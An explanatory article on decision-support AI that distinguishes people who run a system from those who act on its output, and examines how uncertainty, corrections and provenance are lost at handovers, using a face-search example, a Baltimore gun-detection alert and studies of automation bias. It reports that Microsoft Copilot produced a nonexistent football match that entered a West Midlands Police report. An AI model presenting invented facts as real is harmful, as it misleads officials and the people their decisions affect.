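# System users and output users in decision-support AI: who is accountable when one group runs the model and another acts on it

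## Who are system users and output users, and when are they different people?

Decision-support AI is software whose score, match, ranking, alert or text informs a decision that a person formally makes. Banks use it to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to flag patients who may be getting worse, police forces to search photo databases for a face, and employers to rank job applications. Often one person runs the software and another acts on the result, though people who write about these systems tend to speak of "the user", as if one person did both. The two sometimes work in different buildings, and they know different things about the result.

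In a hypothetical case, a detective emails a blurred still from a shop's security camera to her department's imaging unit. An analyst there crops the picture, runs it through a face-recognition program and gets back a list of twenty faces, each with a similarity score. He thinks the third looks closest, so he sends the detective that man's name and photograph with the words "possible match". The detective then arrests the man.

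The analyst is the system user, the person who interacts directly with the AI system, gives it inputs and sees its outputs first-hand. The detective is the output user, a person who decides or acts on the system's output, whether or not she interacts with the system herself. The analyst's email is the handover, the step at which an output, or someone's account of it, passes from a system user to an output user. The man under arrest is the affected person, the person the decision is about. In other settings, the affected person would be a patient, a job applicant or someone claiming a benefit.

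"System user" and "output user" are descriptive terms. Researchers and regulators use several other names for these roles, with slightly different definitions.

### Operators and executors

A careful version of the distinction comes from a workshop paper by researchers at IBM and Cardiff University. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, were interested in interpretability, roughly how far a person can understand why a machine-learning system produced a given result. They argued that nobody can settle whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom, and they set out six roles that people (or, in principle, machines) can hold around a system:

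- Creators build the system or own the intellectual property in it.
- Operators are "agents that interact directly with the machine learning system". They provide its inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors are "agents who make decisions that are informed by the machine learning system". They get their information from operators.
- Decision-subjects feel the effects of what executors decide.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training the system.
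- Examiners audit or investigate it.

The operator is the same as the system user, and the executor is close to the output user. One person can hold several of these roles. When someone plans a drive with a smartphone app, the driver is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. In Tomsett and colleagues' military scenario, different people hold the roles. Analysts operate a system that helps to recognise a target, a mission commander gives the order to engage, and a tribunal may later examine the order. In their bail scenario, the judge is the executor, but either the judge or other court staff may operate the risk-prediction software, so whether one person hands the output to another depends on how the court organises its work.

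Tomsett and colleagues call the role of executor "debatable" when a doctor uses a system that suggests diagnoses or treatments. The doctor makes decisions on the system's advice, and an examiner would hold the doctor responsible for them. But the patient ultimately decides whether to have the treatment, and a parent, guardian or attorney may decide for a child or an incapacitated adult. Tomsett and colleagues list both the patient and medical professionals as executors.

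In the loan scenario, a customer-facing employee enters the application, sees the risk estimate and tells the applicant the outcome. Tomsett and colleagues nevertheless name the lender's senior staff as the executors, because senior staff wrote the business logic that turns an estimate into an offer or a refusal. These executors may never have heard of the applicant. An output user, by contrast, is anyone who decides or acts on an output, so the employee is both system user and output user, however little discretion the job allows. Neither classification is wrong, but a lender would identify different people under each when deciding whom to train or whom to question after a bad refusal.

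Tomsett and colleagues also describe what operators and executors need when they are different people. The operator has to ask the system the right question, decide whether to pass on everything or a summary, and sometimes get more information from the system when the executor has questions. The executor needs explanations of particular outputs. Tomsett and colleagues think an executor who does not operate the system is unlikely to gain much from transparency, by which they mean information about the system's inner workings and its training data. That seems too quick, because a doctor who only hears a risk score over the telephone still has good reason to want to know that the model was trained on data from adults when the patient is six years old.

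The six names have since come into official use. *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?*, a Principles into Practice training resource for people who develop AI in the UK Ministry of Defence, takes the same six headings from the ministry's policy on dependable AI. The resource warns that executors "are not always distinct from the operator" and includes intelligence analysts among its examples of both.

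### Intermediaries before AI

The split between system users and output users is much older than machine learning. In the 1970s, management researchers began to build decision support systems, interactive programs that let a manager call up data, run a model and compare options. Ginzberg and Stohr (1982), in *Decision Support Systems*, defined them as computer-based systems that support decisions in situations where automating the whole process is impossible or undesirable, a definition that fits today's decision-support AI nearly as well. Most offices did not match many enthusiasts' picture of a manager alone at a terminal.

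In *A Framework for the Development of Decision Support Systems* (1980), Ralph Sprague of the University of Hawaii, one of the field's founders, covered both the technology and the roles of several key types of people in building and using a decision support system. In a paper for *Decision Support Systems*, a conference volume he edited with Fick the same year, he expected that most users would need or want a "facilitator" who knew both the problem area and the computer. This facilitator was mainly a builder who shaped the system to the manager's needs. Another paper in that volume, by Peter Keen of MIT, more clearly describes the person who simply ran the system for somebody else.

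Keen reviewed 30 published descriptions of working systems and concluded, among other things, that managers frequently used them "through intermediaries and chauffeurs". The chauffeur's job varied widely in his examples. With a system for managing investment portfolios, secretaries operated the program and managers specified the output they wanted. With a marketing system, a junior researcher with no decision-making authority accounted for half of the use, and the intermediary only pushed buttons. With a system for drawing geographic boundaries, such as police beats, the chauffeur acted as teacher and translator and helped people find as many solutions as possible in the time they had. Chauffeurs of this last kind influence which options the manager sees, whereas pushing buttons adds little to what the manager receives.

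In his paper in the same volume, Sprague also uses a term from Keen and Richard Hackathorn for the case where the intermediary does more than relay. In a "sequential interdependent" decision, one person makes part of the decision and passes it on to someone else. The analyst in the invented police case did this when he reduced twenty faces to one.

Two years later Ginzberg and Stohr separated the "hands-on" user from the consumer of the system's output, whom they described as the person directing what analyses the system should perform. They cared about the consumer because the system was meant to improve that person's decision. Unlike many output users today, a consumer who directs the analyses has at least framed the question. The detective in the invented case did so when she sent the photograph, but a doctor who gets a call about an automatic warning has asked for nothing and may not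 know what the system was looking for.

Watson (2018), in *Revisiting Ralph Sprague's Framework for Developing Decision Support Systems*, recalls that intermediaries often operated decision support systems for executives, even though developers insisted the systems were easy to use. One reason was that programs worked only through typed commands, and another was that some business people of the 1970s were proud of knowing nothing about computers. Watson also describes a bank system that some users ran themselves after training and experience, while others went through an intermediary. Both groups used the same software, so whether one person ran the system for another depended on the people and how they divided the work.

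Ken Eason, a British ergonomist, generalized the distinction in his 1988 book *Information Technology and Organisational Change*. His primary users work with a system frequently and hands-on. Secondary users use it occasionally or through an intermediary, and tertiary users are affected by it or influence its purchase. The secondary category mixes system users with output users, because an occasional user still sees the screen, while someone who relies on an intermediary may never see it.

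Typed commands have mostly gone, but system users and output users can still be different people. The reasons now are more likely to be specialisation and access. A police force may allow only a few trained staff to search a face database, and a hospital may have one nurse watch the risk scores for several wards because the doctors are busy with patients.

### The names in current guidance

Appendix A of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes who does what over an AI system's life. Under operation and monitoring, it lists "system operators" and, separately, "users who interpret or incorporate the output of AI systems", which correspond to system users and output users. NIST does not develop this distinction. Both entries appear in a long list with designers, auditors and managers, and the list does not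 address how an output passes from one to the other. The appendix defines "end users" as people who use the system for specific purposes and interact with it. The detective who received an email fits the entry about interpreting output but fits the definition of an end user poorly. Under NIST's definition, affected individuals need not interact with the system.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, combines both roles in one person. In its *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, the "implementer" relies on a model in everyday work, gets information about the reasons for its result (directly from the model if it is simple, otherwise with extra tools), weighs that information with other evidence and makes a decision about the affected person, the "decision recipient". The ICO accepts that organisations may configure the roles differently,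 but it tells organisations that buy a system to make sure the vendor gives implementers enough training and support to understand the model. If managers in the police department take "implementer" to mean anyone with a login, the vendor will train the analyst but not the detective, who has to weigh the match against everything else in the case.

The EU AI Act applies the single term "deployer" to a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A police department can be one deployer that includes both system users and output users.

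### Five arrangements

Most real cases fall under one of five arrangements, which differ in how far the output user stands from the system.

| Arrangement | Example | System user | Output user | Handover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person in both roles | A driver plans a route with a phone app | The driver | The driver | None |
| Two people in one team | A nurse sees a high risk score and tells the doctor on the ward | The nurse | The doctor | A remark or a note in the record |
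| Two units of one organisation | A police imaging unit runs a face search for a detective squad | The analyst | The detective | An email or written report |
| Two organisations | A recruitment agency ranks applicants by software and sends an employer the top five | The agency's recruiter | The employer's hiring manager | A shortlist |
| One alert to many recipients | A control-room operator forwards a gunshot-detection alert to every patrol car nearby | The operator | Each officer who responds | A broadcast message |

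The doctor on the ward can walk over and look at the screen. The detective would have to know that a full list of faces exists and ask for it. The hiring manager may have no right to see the ranking, or may not know that software produced it. Several officers receive the broadcast alert at once, and each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked it.

The same person can change roles within a day. A doctor who opens the risk screen herself in the afternoon is both a system user and an output user, but when the nurse phones her with the result that night, she is only an output user. Output can also pass through several people. The hiring manager may pass the agency's five names to a panel, whose members are then two steps removed from the software.

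### Which human makes the final decision?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, which can lead people to act on wrong advice or miss what the system did not flag. Researchers have measured it mostly in people who see the system's advice themselves. Overreliance is following an output more often than its accuracy justifies. For example, a detective overrelies on a face search if she treats every result as right when the search puts forward the right person six times in ten. Someone who never checks a nearly perfect system shows automation bias but little overreliance, and the habit will rarely cause errors.

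Corroboration is evidence that supports a conclusion and does not come from the AI output. A phone record that places the suspect in the shop would count, but the analyst's opinion that the two faces look alike would not, because he was looking at faces the program had picked for their likeness.

Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor a system, understand its outputs and override or stop it. Where the roles are separate, these abilities may belong to different people. The analyst can notice that the program performs badly on blurred pictures, while the detective can decide not to make the arrest. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone entitled to ask, such as a court or the affected person. Liability is legal exposure to damages or penalties for harm. One party may be accountable and another liable, as when a detective has to explain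 an arrest in court and the city that employs her pays the compensation.

Organisations often assure people that "a human makes the final decision". That is true in the invented case, but it leaves open which human. The analyst decided which of twenty faces to send, and the detective decided to make an arrest. If she needed a warrant, the last decision before the arrest was made by a judge, who had seen the least of the program's output. Ginzberg and Stohr noticed the same pattern among executives, who they thought ratified decisions more often than they made them. In their account, staff worked through the alternatives and recommended one, and the manager accepted it.

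So the assurance could refer to someone who saw the whole output but had no power over the arrest, or to someone who had that power but saw only one face. Each might assume the other is doing the checking. The assurance could even be true of the lender in Tomsett and colleagues' scenario. There, an employee tells the applicant the outcome, which was produced by a rule a senior colleague wrote months before, and neither may have considered whether this applicant should have the loan.

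## What is lost when an AI output passes from one person to another?

In the invented police case, the analyst drew a conclusion from twenty scored faces and sent the detective only the conclusion.

March and Simon, in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958), use the term "uncertainty absorption" for when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient has little way to judge the inference itself, so she has to rely on her trust in the sender and what she knows of his biases. March and Simon thought this gave the sender influence, because colleagues who later receive his inference tend to treat it as a fact and build on it.

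An organisation could not function if everyone forwarded everything, so some absorption is necessary. Huber's *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (1986), a review for the US Army, includes a chapter with Richard Daft on how senders summarise and modify messages. Summarising shortens a message while keeping its meaning, for example by replacing a long table with its average. Modifying a message changes its meaning, and senders sometimes do this without knowing it and often with good intentions.

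When someone passes on only part of an AI output, it can be hard to tell whether that part is a fair summary or a misleading one. Suppose a face recognition search returns twenty faces, and the analyst sends the detective only the third. If that face scored far above the other nineteen, sending it alone was a fair summary. If it scored barely above the next-highest face, sending it alone made a weak result look strong. The detective cannot tell which, because the analyst did not send the other scores.

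Forensic scientists have a similar problem. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) models an examiner who analyses physical evidence and a decision maker who receives the examiner's evaluation of it. Each has their own background information, and the examiner's information affects how he describes what he found. Suppose the analyst chose the third man partly because he knew the man had a conviction for shoplifting. A detective who later discovers the conviction will take it as new support for the match, although the analyst has already counted it.

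### The degree of confidence

Huber and Daft reprint an anecdote about an order that changed on its way down the US Army's 1st Air Cavalry Division in Vietnam in 1967. Division headquarters told a brigade never to burn hamlets. The brigade told a battalion not to burn any unless it was absolutely convinced that Viet Cong fighters were inside. The battalion told an infantry company to burn the hamlet if it thought any were there, and the company commander told his troops to burn it. This is only one anecdote, it concerns orders, and Huber and Daft chose it because it is dramatic. But it shows how the required level of confidence can fall from certainty to belief between one message and the next, and the troops had no way of knowing about the change.

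Confidence in a face search result could rise as it is passed along, even if nobody lies. An analyst's "weak candidate, poor image" could become "possible match" in his email, "we have a match" in the squad room and "suspect identified" in the case file. Research that Huber and Daft reviewed found that senders leave out details that do not seem to fit, fill gaps to make an account coherent, and lean towards what they already expected. Senders also adjust a message to what they think the recipient needs, and they probably lose more of it when they are overworked. Most of these studies date from the 1950s to the 1970s and none concerned AI, so they support a general tendency but do not show how often it occurs.

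Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, compared what happened to the outputs of one AI tool at two regional planning bodies in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. The tool, UrbanSim, is a simulation program that uses machine learning to predict how a policy would affect housing, land prices and travel twenty years ahead. Planners and modellers ran the program, then presented the results to other people with a stake in the plans.

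Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) summarises Leonardi and Leavell's study of how Ocean's and Mountain's planners presented UrbanSim's simulations to their audiences. Ocean's planners showed 3D graphics, stressed how fine-grained the data were and told audiences what "will happen". Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, limited the detail and presented the program as one aid to their own judgement. UrbanSim gave its most speculative scenarios the same polish as its reliable ones, so Mountain's planners had to remove the false precision themselves. From 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, Leonardi and Leavell concluded that Ocean's audiences came to confuse the simulation with the future and saw little need for the planners, while Mountain's audiences still distinguished the simulation from the future.

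Other differences between the two bodies may explain some of this. The study looked at how people regarded the forecasts and the planners, and did not test whether Mountain made better plans. Mountain's method also has a drawback, because it kept people aware of uncertainty partly by showing them less. Someone who sees a plain chart may have a truer sense of how uncertain a forecast is than someone who sees a 3D view of a street, but less material to check it with.

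Too much hedging can also do harm. Leonardi and Leavell give the example of transport nurses, who help doctors decide whether to move critically ill children to specialist hospitals. The nurses condense measurements and observations into a short numerical summary of the child's condition. Doctors may accept a transfer too early if the summary looks too certain, or delay lifesaving care if it looks too doubtful.

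### The inputs, and the value of a second check

An output also depends on what went into it. The analyst cropped the photograph and chose which database to search, and a different crop might have produced a different list. A nurse who reports a risk score may know that a blood test was still missing when the program calculated it, but a doctor who hears only the score does not.

Some inputs are never written down. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* describes valuation models that use a few quantities, such as a company's future cash flows. These quantities depend on oil prices, tax policy and many other factors that the model leaves out, and each investor weighs those factors differently, based on experience. Practitioners use the models cautiously because they know the models handle uncertainty imperfectly. A colleague who receives only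 the resulting price lacks the experience that made the model's users cautious.

Missing inputs also make it harder for the output user to check the result. Unless she knows what the system user looked at, she cannot tell whether she is looking at anything different. The figures in the following example were chosen to make the arithmetic clear and do not describe any real police force.

Suppose a police force runs 10,000 face searches. The program puts the right person first in 45% of them (4,500) and a wrong person first in 32.5% (3,250). In the other 2,250, it returns nobody. When it returns a name, the name is right in 4,500 of 7,750 cases, or 58%.

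An analyst now compares the photographs and decides which names to pass on. He passes on 95% of the right names (4,275) and 30% of the wrong ones (975). Of the 5,250 names that reach the detective, 81% are right.

The detective then makes her own check. Like the analyst, she passes 95% of right names and 30% of wrong ones. Her errors are independent of his, so she is no more likely to pass a wrong name that he passed than any other wrong name. She passes 4,061 right names and 293 wrong ones, so 93% of the names she acts on are right.

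But suppose she checks by looking at the same two photographs. The 975 wrong names the analyst passed mostly belong to people who look like the man in the picture, so she will probably make the same mistake. If she passes 90% of them, 878 wrong names remain alongside the 4,061 right ones, and only 82% of the names are right.

| Stage | Right names | Wrong names | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
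| The program returns a name | 4,500 | 3,250 | 58% |
| The analyst passes it on | 4,275 | 975 | 81% |
| The detective passes it, with independent errors | 4,061 | 293 | 93% |
| The detective passes it, after viewing the same photographs | 4,061 | 878 | 82% |

Expressed as odds, a returned name starts at 4,500 to 3,250, or about 1.4 to 1, in favor of being right before anyone checks it. The analyst is 3.2 times as likely to pass a right name as a wrong one (95% divided by 30%), so his approval raises the odds by that factor, to 4.4 to 1. If the detective then checks independently, her approval multiplies the odds by 3.2 again, to nearly 14 to 1. If she looks at the same photographs instead, her approval multiplies them by only 1.06 (95% divided by 90%), to 4.6 to 1. A second check therefore helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first check's errors.

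The weaker check also throws out more right names (214) than it catches wrong ones (fewer than 100), which the percentages don't show. A force that considered the two mistakes equally bad would do better to skip the check.

The detective may be even worse off if she does not know that her check repeats the analyst's. She will think two people have examined the match independently and that it is 93% likely to be right, when the true figure is 82%. *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (2013) describes a reasoning program built to avoid this mistake. Given a radio report and a news report of the same event, the program at first treats them as resting on separate evidence, but keeps checking for signs of a common source. If it finds one, it treats both reports as resting on a single piece of evidence. The detective can make the same correction only if the handover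 includes what the analyst looked at. A phone record would be a more independent check, because an error in visual comparison has no bearing on where the suspect's phone was.

### Later corrections

An output can also be withdrawn after someone has passed it on. This happened on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where armed police detained a sixteen-year-old who was holding a bag of crisps.

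Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, a program that searches security camera images for objects that look like firearms. According to its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the school system's safety department are supposed to review each alert, validate or cancel it, and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

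At 7:04 p.m. that Monday, Omnilert issued an alert about a student, Taki Allen. By 7:06 three people had reviewed and cancelled it: the school system's executive director of safety, a safety manager and a state school-safety facilitator with the county police department. Under the protocol, the cancellation closed the matter.

At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon". Allen told WMAR, in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, that about eight police cars arrived and officers got out with their guns pointed at him. They made him kneel and handcuffed him at least seventeen minutes after the alert had been cancelled.

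Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal had opened it in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the picture. Investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

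People in both organisations had made the correction together, and the school system had sent it. But the principal's report went to the resource officer and then to the precinct, outside Omnilert's notifications, so a cancellation inside the system could not reach the precinct. According to WMAR, the inspector general made a similar point, that the school system loses control over the alert notifications once police are involved.

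The report also no longer conveyed how uncertain the alert was. The Banner reported that Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% had warranted contacting the police. An unvalidated alert is therefore weak evidence of a gun. The patrol officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon, which sounded far stronger, and the principal's position may have made it more credible.

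The alert went to fifteen people, although the safety department needed only a few to review the picture. Any recipient could notice a mistake, but each additional one could also act on the alert without seeing the cancellation. The inspector general recommended that the department reconsider how many people receive alerts.

### The fact that AI was involved

In the Kenwood case the principal at least knew that software had raised the alarm. In Birmingham, England, senior police officers used information from an AI tool without knowing where it came from.

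Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police advised the city's Safety Advisory Group, which the council convenes to consider safety at events, and on 16 October the group decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend. The decision caused a national dispute, and the group arranged to review it on 24 October. In their report for that meeting, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

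There had been no such match. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the police material and described in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) how hard it was to learn where the match had come from. The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee said the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

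Guildford had already given Parliament two other explanations. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that on 1 December he blamed the error on "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. Within a week he wrote to the committee that it had come from Copilot. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that officers had not at first told Guildford about it. It accepted that he had not deliberately misled it but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because he had been asked about AI on 1 December and had five weeks to find out.

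Jewish News, in *Ex-police chief and three other officers under investigation*, attributes the ban to safety concerns based on an inaccurate police report. But the invented match appeared in writing a week after the group had decided on the ban, so it could affect only the later review, which was supposed to consider the question completely afresh. Other material from Copilot came earlier. On 10 October the officer in command of the operation wrote to the group's chair about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before, and the Home Affairs Committee found that officers had gathered some of the letter's questionable information through an AI search. Senior officers later repeated inaccurate claims from Copilot, both to the group and to Parliament.

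Copilot should not be blamed for the whole report, because several of the eight inaccuracies Cooke lists look like ordinary human distortion. The report stated that 5,000 Dutch police officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 to the British officers as the number in Paris for a different match. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, meaning that officers gave too much weight to evidence that supported their existing view of Maccabi's supporters.

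Knowing that Copilot had been used would have given readers a specific reason to check the West Ham match, which would have taken a minute with a fixture list. In the police report, the match looked like any other police information. Cooke also found that some of the report's contents had never passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. People outside the force could not see that the usual check had been skipped.

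The Home Affairs Committee thought the Safety Advisory Group should have examined the police account of events in Amsterdam more critically, and pointed out that those events were a matter of public record. It also found that such groups are not equipped to challenge evidence in politically sensitive cases. Both points seem fair. The group had grounds to ask for better evidence, but its members were unlikely to think of asking whether a football match had taken place.

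### AI-drafted reports and notes

In Birmingham, people wrote the document and a few statements in it came from an AI tool, but some American police officers now start with an AI draft of the whole report. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that turns the audio from an officer's camera into a written account. The officer then edits and signs it.

The officer is the system user, and the output users are the supervisors, prosecutors and judges who later read the report. They generally take it as the officer's own account. If Draft One mishears a sentence or adds a likely detail, and the officer leaves it in, a prosecutor cannot tell it from something the officer remembers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original draft, so a defence lawyer could not compare it with the signed report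 to see what the officer had changed.

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, addresses both problems. Police agencies must have a policy requiring any report written wholly or partly with AI to include a statement of that fact and the program's name. The officer must sign to confirm that he or she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on. Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, also requires a disclosure and the author's certification that the report is accurate, but it doesn't require agencies to keep the draft.

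Saving the AI's draft is probably more useful than labeling the report. A statement that a report was written "either fully or in part" with AI covers both an officer who let the program correct his spelling and one who signed its draft unread. If every report from a department carries the statement, prosecutors will soon stop noticing it. A saved draft lets someone trace a particular sentence, but they have to ask for the draft and have time to compare it with the report. Neither measure obviously fits what happened in Birmingham, because an officer who looks up one fact with a chatbot and types it into a briefing may not think of the briefing as AI-written.

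Doctors use similar programs to draft notes from recorded consultations, and the next doctor to treat the patient may rely on those notes. Medical disclosure rules are mostly meant to benefit patients. A 2025 Texas law, SB 1188, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a notice on AI-generated messages to patients about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Neither law requires a label in the note for the next doctor.

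Under the two California laws, an AI-drafted police report keeps its label after an officer reviews it, but an AI-drafted message to a patient needs no label once a doctor has reviewed it. The medical rule makes sense if doctors reliably catch errors. If a doctor misses one, the patient receives it with no indication that a program wrote the message.

Social workers' notes can pass through more hands, and over a longer time. Suppose a mother tells a social worker that some evenings she feels she cannot cope, and a program that drafts notes from the recording shortens this to "mother reports being unable to cope". The social worker may read the phrase and remember what the mother meant. A colleague who takes over the case two years later, or a judge deciding where the child should live, has only the phrase. By then the recording may be gone, and the social worker may have left the job.

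## How far do people follow AI outputs, and does distance from the system matter?

People often change their judgements to fit an AI output, but how often depends heavily on the task, and they also ignore good advice and accept bad advice. Most experiments test one person who sees the system directly. Very few study people who receive its output secondhand, such as a judge who reads a social worker's AI-drafted note two years later. In two that do, people followed AI advice more when they believed that another person had checked it or had the final say over it.

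### How researchers measure following

Suppose a face search names a man the detective already suspected, and she arrests him. Her decision matches the output, but the output may not have influenced it. To distinguish agreement from influence, researchers usually ask people for a judgement, show them the advice and then ask again.

The second answer is informative only if the first judgement and the advice differed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts such cases into four outcomes. If the person was right and the AI was wrong, she either keeps her judgement (correct self-reliance) or gives it up (over-reliance). If she was wrong and the AI was right, she either switches (correct AI reliance) or keeps her wrong answer (incorrect self-reliance). Counting every switch to a wrong answer as over-reliance is rather strict, because someone who sensibly follows a system that is right nine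 times in ten will sometimes do this.

When the judgement is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a manager rates an applicant at 50, sees that the AI's rating is 80 and settles on 65, she has moved halfway to the AI's rating, which gives its advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted the AI's rating.

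### When people see the advice themselves

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, received a recommendation and then forecast again. They gave the recommendation an estimated weight of 0.65 when it came from a company's AI, and 0.55 when it came from either a personal AI or a human expert. The confidence interval for the human expert is 0.37 to 0.71, so the experiment does not show that people trusted the company's AI more than the human expert.

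People followed an algorithm much less in an experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal justice (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). A share of cases and a weight of advice are different measures, but one fixed human tendency is hard to reconcile with both results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

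In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, some participants in a simulated flight task had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. In a follow-up in 2000, participants made fewer of these errors if the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

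Splitting the work between two people could weaken that protection. A detective who believes the imaging unit is responsible for the match may feel accountable only for how she carries out the arrest. This is an inference, because each participant in those experiments was responsible for the whole task.

Wrong advice also leads to mistakes in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, clinicians who would otherwise make 20 mistakes in 100 cases would make about 25.

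People's opinions of advice do not reliably predict whether they will follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the three groups' donations did not differ. Since human advice made no difference either, the donations may have been hard to influence.

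People also rely on a system more sensibly when they know how accurate it is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged whether the speakers were lying. When they had a poor AI adviser and no information about its quality, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered once the researchers revealed the adviser's accuracy. An output user who gets only a short message from a colleague may not know how accurate the system is.

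In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that a person and an AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do well when the person was more accurate than the AI, which is less common now than when most of those experiments took place. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, also calls it a fairly consistent finding that a person using a decision aid does not outperform the better of the two.

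Meyer adds that a person can contribute something meaningful only if she has information besides the system's output, such as the detective's phone record.

### Ignoring advice, and following it selectively

Meyer writes that people often give decision aids too little weight and only sometimes too much. He cites a review in which clinicians used decision support in 34.2% of the cases where they could have.

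Judges also often override risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the available studies that judges rely too heavily on the scores, and they describe the overall effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions as modest at most. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time.

Overriding a score does not necessarily mean checking it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges chose useful information. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of later misconduct.

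People may also follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. In one of the experiments, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the affected person's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human.

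The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but selective following may also be less common among officials than among the public.

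If people do follow AI outputs selectively, it can happen twice when one person runs the system and another acts on its output. An analyst can pass on the matches that fit his suspicions, and a detective who shares those suspicions can act on the ones that fit them best.

### When another person relays or checks the advice

Output users see less of the output than the people in these experiments, and they often receive it before forming a view of their own. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which people gave an algorithm's recommendation much more weight if they saw it before making a decision than after. Experiments that collect a first estimate before showing the advice may therefore understate how far output users would follow it.

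Zysk and colleagues tested the effect of a third party. They asked 181 people to imagine that they led a team with a vacancy. Each participant rated three fictional applications, received a recommendation for each and rated it again. What the researchers said about the recommendation differed between four groups:

| What participants believed | Average weight of advice |
| --- | --- |
| The recommendation came from an AI system | 0.06 |
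| It came from an AI system whose priorities they had set themselves | 0.30 |
| It came from a colleague who had used the AI system | 0.25 |
| It came from the AI system, and an experienced colleague had verified it | 0.33 |

If a participant first rated an applicant at 50 and the recommendation was 80, these weights would raise the rating to about 52 if the advice came from the AI alone, and to about 60 if a colleague had verified it. The difference between verified and AI-alone advice was the only comparison with the AI-alone group that was statistically significant (p = 0.011, against the researchers' threshold of 0.0125). The difference for advice relayed by a colleague was not significant (p = 0.068), so it is unclear whether relaying has an effect.

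There was no colleague, and the researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. The experiment measured how much people used the advice, not whether they were right to use it. Giving a recommendation more weight would be reasonable if an experienced colleague really had checked it. But participants had only the researchers' claim that this had happened, much like an output user who reads "verified by the imaging unit" in an email.

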